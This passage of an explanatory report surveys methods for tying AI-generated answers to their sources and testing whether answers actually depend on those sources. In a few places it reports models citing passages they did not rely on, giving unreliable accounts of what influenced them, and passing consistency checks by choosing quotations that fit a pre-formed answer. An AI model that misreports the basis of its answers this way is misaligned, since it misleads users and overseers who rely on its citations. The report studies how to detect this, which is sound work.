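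The usual fines also give lawyers more reason to check that a case exists than to read it, though reading is the more useful check. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and a brief cites 20 cases. Looking up each case for a minute costs $100, and reading the relevant pages for ten minutes each costs $1,000. Against a fine of $3,000, the lookup pays for itself if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing the fine, while the reading needs more than a 33% chance. Suspensions and lost clients cost much more than that, and conscientious lawyers read the cases anyway, but the others have an incentive to confirm only that each case exists.

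A random sample would help courts, as it would the benefits office. If clerks checked every citation in a few hundred briefs each year, and in some from before 2022, they could see whether bad citations had become more or less common. The older briefs would provide a baseline, since lawyers made mistakes before chatbots existed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's checking software found several citation errors in briefs from before language models.

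## Ways to tie a claim to its source

A court can order a lawyer to file a copy of every decision a brief relies on. Developers can build similar requirements into an AI system, so that software rejects some bad citations before a reader sees them.

Suppose someone asks an assistant how long a lighthouse had a keeper. The assistant has a leaflet with three sentences: "The lighthouse opened in 1874 with a resident keeper. The tower stood empty from 1940 to 1945. The last keeper left in 1962." The assistant answers 88 years. The right answer is 83, because the tower stood empty for five of those years. Each of the next three designs can fail to catch this mistake.

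### Quotations that software checks

In the simplest design, the model quotes its sources and software searches them for the exact words. For example, an assistant might quote a leaflet as saying that a lighthouse "opened in 1874 with a resident keeper" and that the "last keeper left in 1962". Both quotations pass, and the reader concludes that the lighthouse had a keeper for 88 years. The software can confirm that the words are in the leaflet, but not that the assistant skipped a sentence between them that could change that conclusion.

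String matching is fast enough to run on every quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of facts about plants and animals in which a model had attached quotations to 5.4 million entries. One query checked them all in about eleven minutes and found 90.12% word for word in the source text. Some of the other 536,000 were false alarms, because the database stored quotation marks in a different form. According to the paper, a match doesn't prove that the quotation supports the entry.

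Software can also copy the quotation from the source, so the model cannot change the words. Willison describes this pattern, which Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting.

Quotations taken out of context seem to be rare, at least in short answers. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question ten times, almost entirely in quotations, and kept the answer with the fewest unquoted words. In a sample of 1,383 citations from these answers, they found three faults, all quotations taken out of context. One came from a quiz that asked students whether the quoted statement was correct.

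### What rewriting adds and what it costs

Quotations are easy to check but often make poor answers. A list of quotations can give the facts without the conclusion, as in the lighthouse answer. For questions that required combining several pages, Worledge's team found this fault in about half of the unhelpful quoted answers they examined. When the question asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, the usual fault was language unsuited to that age, because few web pages are written for young children.

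In a 2024 test of this trade-off, 31 people judged seven systems' answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from plain search snippets to free rewriting. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% along this range, while the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. Both figures compare search snippets with answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources and software later matched to web pages. Checking a sentence in those answers took up to three times as long as checking a quoted one. Even a close paraphrase took over 40% longer to check than a quotation.

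The usefulness scale ran only from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would take the average from the lowest possible score to the highest. The percentage presumably comes from rescaled ratings, and it doesn't mean people found the answers three times as useful. The checking times are per sentence. Condensed answers, which could shorten and combine quotations but add nothing, averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted answers, so the difference in checking time for a whole answer is probably smaller.

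| Kind of answer | Faulty citations in the sample | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 3 of 1,383 (0.2%) | Quotation out of context |
| Condensed from quotations | 23 of 998 (2.3%) | Source less specific than the claim |
| Gemini with its "Double-check response" links | 28 of 244 (11.5%) | Source shares only keywords with the claim |
| GPT-4 with citations added afterwards | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | Source shares only keywords with the claim |

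Rewriting alone doesn't explain the decline. People found the condensed answers about as useful as Gemini's, yet Gemini's share of properly cited sentences was more than 80% lower. GPT-4 wrote the condensed answers from quotations it already had, while the two systems in the bottom rows looked for at least some of their sources after writing. A developer who wants readable answers can therefore keep most of the benefit of quotation by having the model write from quotations.

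Later experiments have tested other ways to save checking time. In the 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues, people found checking three passages quicker and less demanding than checking a whole article. The highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2025 also saved time. Both experiments varied the help readers got with checking rather than how freely the model wrote, so they don't update the 2024 comparison. Current models may well condense quotations with fewer faults than GPT-4 did.

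### Choosing the evidence first

Another design has the model select its evidence before it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out relevant passages. Software locates them in the documents by string matching and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
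3. The model writes one sentence at a time, using the next group and the sentences it has already written.

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence. For the lighthouse, the model might select the sentences about 1874 and 1962 and write that it had a keeper for 88 years. The reader gets a direct answer with two short pieces of evidence, but the answer is wrong if the selection step misses the war years.

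When writing, the model can still use text outside the selected passages, because it receives the documents with those passages marked and everything after the last one cut off. It could therefore use the unmarked sentence about the war and write 83 years, which is correct but doesn't follow from the two cited sentences. Something similar happened in the experiment, where annotators judged 109 sentences in the summaries unsupported. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the marked passage or the next one.

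Slobodkin's team compared the method with a standard prompt that made the same model, Google's Gemini, cite whole documents as it wrote.

| | Summaries, whole documents cited | Summaries, evidence first | Questions, whole documents cited | Questions, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Average time to check | 47 s | 22 s | 59 s | 35 s |
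| Cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 75 tokens | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens |

Summaries were less well supported partly because a short passage is less likely than a whole document to contain every detail in the summary. Readers can still open the document if the passage isn't enough.

The method takes more computation. A ten-sentence answer requires twelve calls to the model: one to select, one to plan and one for each sentence. The version in the table combined planning and writing in a single call but was still slower than ordinary generation. A mistake in the selection step can also carry through to the answer.

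Worledge and her co-authors used a stricter arrangement for their condensed answers, in which GPT-4 saw the question and the quoted answer but not the original pages. This stops the model from borrowing nearby text, but not from using its memory. In another condition, they allowed GPT-4 to add information. When the question was who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, GPT-4 correctly added the name Elaine Stritch and kept the citation, although the quoted answer described the role without naming the actress.

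### Pointers to exact passages

Some companies now offer citation as a feature of their model APIs. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such feature. A developer submits documents, and software splits them into sentences or uses blocks that the developer has defined. Claude writes its answer with citations in a fixed internal format, which software converts into the cited text and its location. The location is a character range in plain text, a page number in a PDF, or a block number.

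For the lighthouse, the assistant would write "88 years" and point to the first and third sentences of the leaflet, and the software would copy both sentences exactly. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This prevents invented sources and altered quotations, but a pointer to a sentence about the tower's height would be equally valid, even though that sentence wouldn't support the answer.

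Developers also can't assume that every claim gets a citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract a list of facts to check that each has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. A prompt that asks only for data in a rigid format may produce few citations or none. The feature can't cite images, or scanned pages without extractable text. It adds little direct cost, since it uses some extra input tokens but Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output.

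When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it said the citations point to the passages Claude "uses to generate responses". The supporting evidence was an internal test in which "recall accuracy" rose by up to 15%, and a customer's report that problems with invented sources and formatting had fallen from 10% to zero. Neither result shows that an answer depended on the passage it cites. For example, in the documentation, a user provides a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and asks what colour the grass and sky are. Claude answers correctly and cites each sentence, but it would surely have given the same answer without the document.

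### Citations for parts of a sentence

In that example, "the grass is green" and "the sky is blue" have separate pointers within the same sentence. Citing each part of a sentence separately tells the reader which source to check for each fact. "The lighthouse opened in 1874 [1] and is 31 metres tall [2]" is clearer than the same sentence with both markers at the end. If a sentence says that a storm broke the lamp and caused a flood, but its source doesn't mention the flood, a marker straight after "lamp" shows that the flood has no source.

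Human editors often place citations inside sentences. In *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, Cao and Wang (2024) found such citations in 85% of 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Models did this much less. Without special training, GPT-4 placed only about one citation inside a sentence for every four or five sentences it wrote, and GPT-3.5 fewer than one for every ten.

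Cao and Wang then trained two open models on Wikipedia paragraphs. Both began to cite parts of sentences more often, but only Llama 2 13B's citations became clearly better supported, by 8 to 14 points, while support for Vicuna 7B's hardly changed. Both models' answers also covered slightly fewer of the facts in the original paragraphs.

Dividing the source into smaller passages can also make citations worse. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that when models had to cite individual sentences, they sometimes cited many scattered fragments instead of one good one. In one case a reader would have had to find nine fragments, most of which didn't matter. The best passage size also depended on the model. On one set of answers, the small Llama 8B cited better than Llama 70B when passages were short (0.536 against 0.398 on a combined score for recall and precision), but worse when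 they were longer (0.547 against 0.677 or more). Developers should therefore test the passage size with the model they plan to use.

### Repairing citations after writing

Repair systems let the model write freely, then correct the text. In Gao, Dai and colleagues' *RARR* (2022), a model turns a finished text into questions, searches the web for each and compares the best evidence with the text. If they disagree, the model edits the text as little as possible. In the paper's example, a text states that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gives about two hours, so the system changes the number and lists the article as evidence.

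The measured improvements were moderate. *PURR* (2023) reports that RARR raised the automatic support score for answers to factual questions by Google's PaLM model from 44.7 to 53.8 while keeping most of the original text. Another editor reached 63.9 but changed far more, so judging editors by support alone would favour heavy editing.

In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) repair only an answer's citations. They found that about 80% of the unverifiable facts in one model's answers appeared in a retrieved document other than the one the model had cited. Their software compares each claim with all the retrieved documents and cites the most similar ones instead. The best simple version ranked documents by the words they shared with the claim and by their relevance to the question. It raised a combined measure of answer quality by about 15% relative to the original, and took roughly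 0.015 seconds per claim. The test covered only 50 questions, but human experts scored the answers.

This method can improve support but does nothing to make citations faithful, because it picks a document for resembling the claim, just as a post-rationalising model does. It may happen to pick the document the model used, especially if only one document contains the fact. But if the model answered from memory, the software will cite the best match and make a false account of the answer's source more convincing. The method also keeps the number of citations per claim the same, so a claim that no document supports still ends up with one. Maheshwari and his co-authors considered using the model's attention to identify which documents it had used, but mostly left this for later work.

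RARR is different when it edits the text. The figure of two hours came from the article, so the citation is faithful for that corrected detail. When the evidence agrees with the original text, RARR changes nothing, and the evidence has no influence on the claim.

Detecting a bad citation also seems easier than finding the right replacement. *AtomCite* (2026) checks whether a cited page of a long document supports a claim, and with Gemini it judged about 93% of citations correctly. But when it suggested other pages for citations that models had got wrong on their own, only 51% to 59% of its suggestions were on the list of accepted pages. That list was incomplete, so the true success rate is probably higher. *VeriCite* (2025) checks earlier, using an entailment model to filter the statements in a draft and in the selected evidence before the system writes its final answer. Readers should then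 get fewer unsupported claims.

### Saying that an answer came from memory

A model that answers from memory could label its answer as such. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) proposes citing a model's internal knowledge as well as documents. Three people rated how convincing its references were and how hard they were to verify. These ratings are useful for deciding how to display citations, but they can't establish whether a claim labelled as internal knowledge came from the model's weights.

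A prompt probably isn't enough to get accurate labels. Van Dort and Heuss told Llama 3.1 not to cite information from its own knowledge, but it cited according to matching names instead. In tests by Zhou and her co-authors, some frontier models also gave unreliable accounts of what had influenced them.

Software could provide a more modest label without relying on the model's account. It would ask the question again without the documents and, if the answer stayed the same, show the label "The model also gives this answer without the source." This takes one extra call and is easy to verify. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the label would have appeared on about half of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, including most of those that came from memory.

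But most of the labelled answers followed the passages when the facts changed, so the label doesn't show that the model ignored its source. The label would be most useful for rules that change, such as the benefits office's income limit, because staff would know that the model already has a figure in its weights that may become outdated.

### Why a quotation doesn't prove dependence

GopherCite wrote its claim first and then chose a quotation, so the quotation couldn't have produced the claim. Requiring the model to quote first helps, but it ensures only that the quotation is in the model's context when it writes the answer. The model may still favour an answer as soon as it reads the question, select quotations that agree with it, and then write what it would have written anyway.

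In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to write out quotations and then an answer based on them. The answers sometimes didn't match the quotations, so the researchers added a second stage of training that taught the model to prefer answers that did. Citation quality improved, but the model could also pass a consistency check by choosing quotations that fit an answer it already had.

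Developers can test whether an answer depends on a quotation by editing the quotation, which is unusually easy in designs that choose evidence first. After the model selects its quotations, software can change one fact, such as 1874 to 1878, and pass the edited quotation to the writing step. If that step uses the quotation, it will calculate 84 years instead of 88. If the answer stays at 88, the date came from somewhere else. For a clean test, the writing step shouldn't receive the original documents unless software makes the same change in them.

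When one call does everything, as with Anthropic's feature, the developer has to edit the documents before submitting them. They have to change every copy of the fact, including those in titles and captions, or the test will have the same flaw that inflated the first results from Abbas's team.

An organisation whose documents change over time has a simpler option. The benefits office can run the same questions with last year's guidance and this year's. Both editions are real, so their dates and cross-references already agree, and they are less likely than an invented figure to look suspicious to the model. The assistant should give the limit from whichever edition it was given. If it gives the same limit both times, it isn't following the guidance.

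A test before release could work as follows:

1. Choose questions whose answers differ between the two versions of the documents, including some that the model can answer without either.
2. Run each question several times with each version, because the answer may vary even when the documents don't.
3. Count how often the answer keeps the wrong version's fact, and separately how often the cited passage doesn't contain the fact in the answer.
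4. Set the highest acceptable rate beforehand, and repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the search software changes.

If the assistant gets all of 300 randomly chosen questions right, the office can be 95% confident that the true failure rate on such questions is below 1%. If it gets all of 59 right, the office can be equally confident that the rate is below 5%. These runs are cheap compared with paying people to read sources, and the office can score simple facts such as amounts and dates automatically.

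The test should run alongside a check that the source supports the claim, such as the one by Onweller and colleagues. An assistant could copy a figure correctly from the guidance but apply it to the wrong group of claimants, and changing the figure wouldn't expose that mistake.
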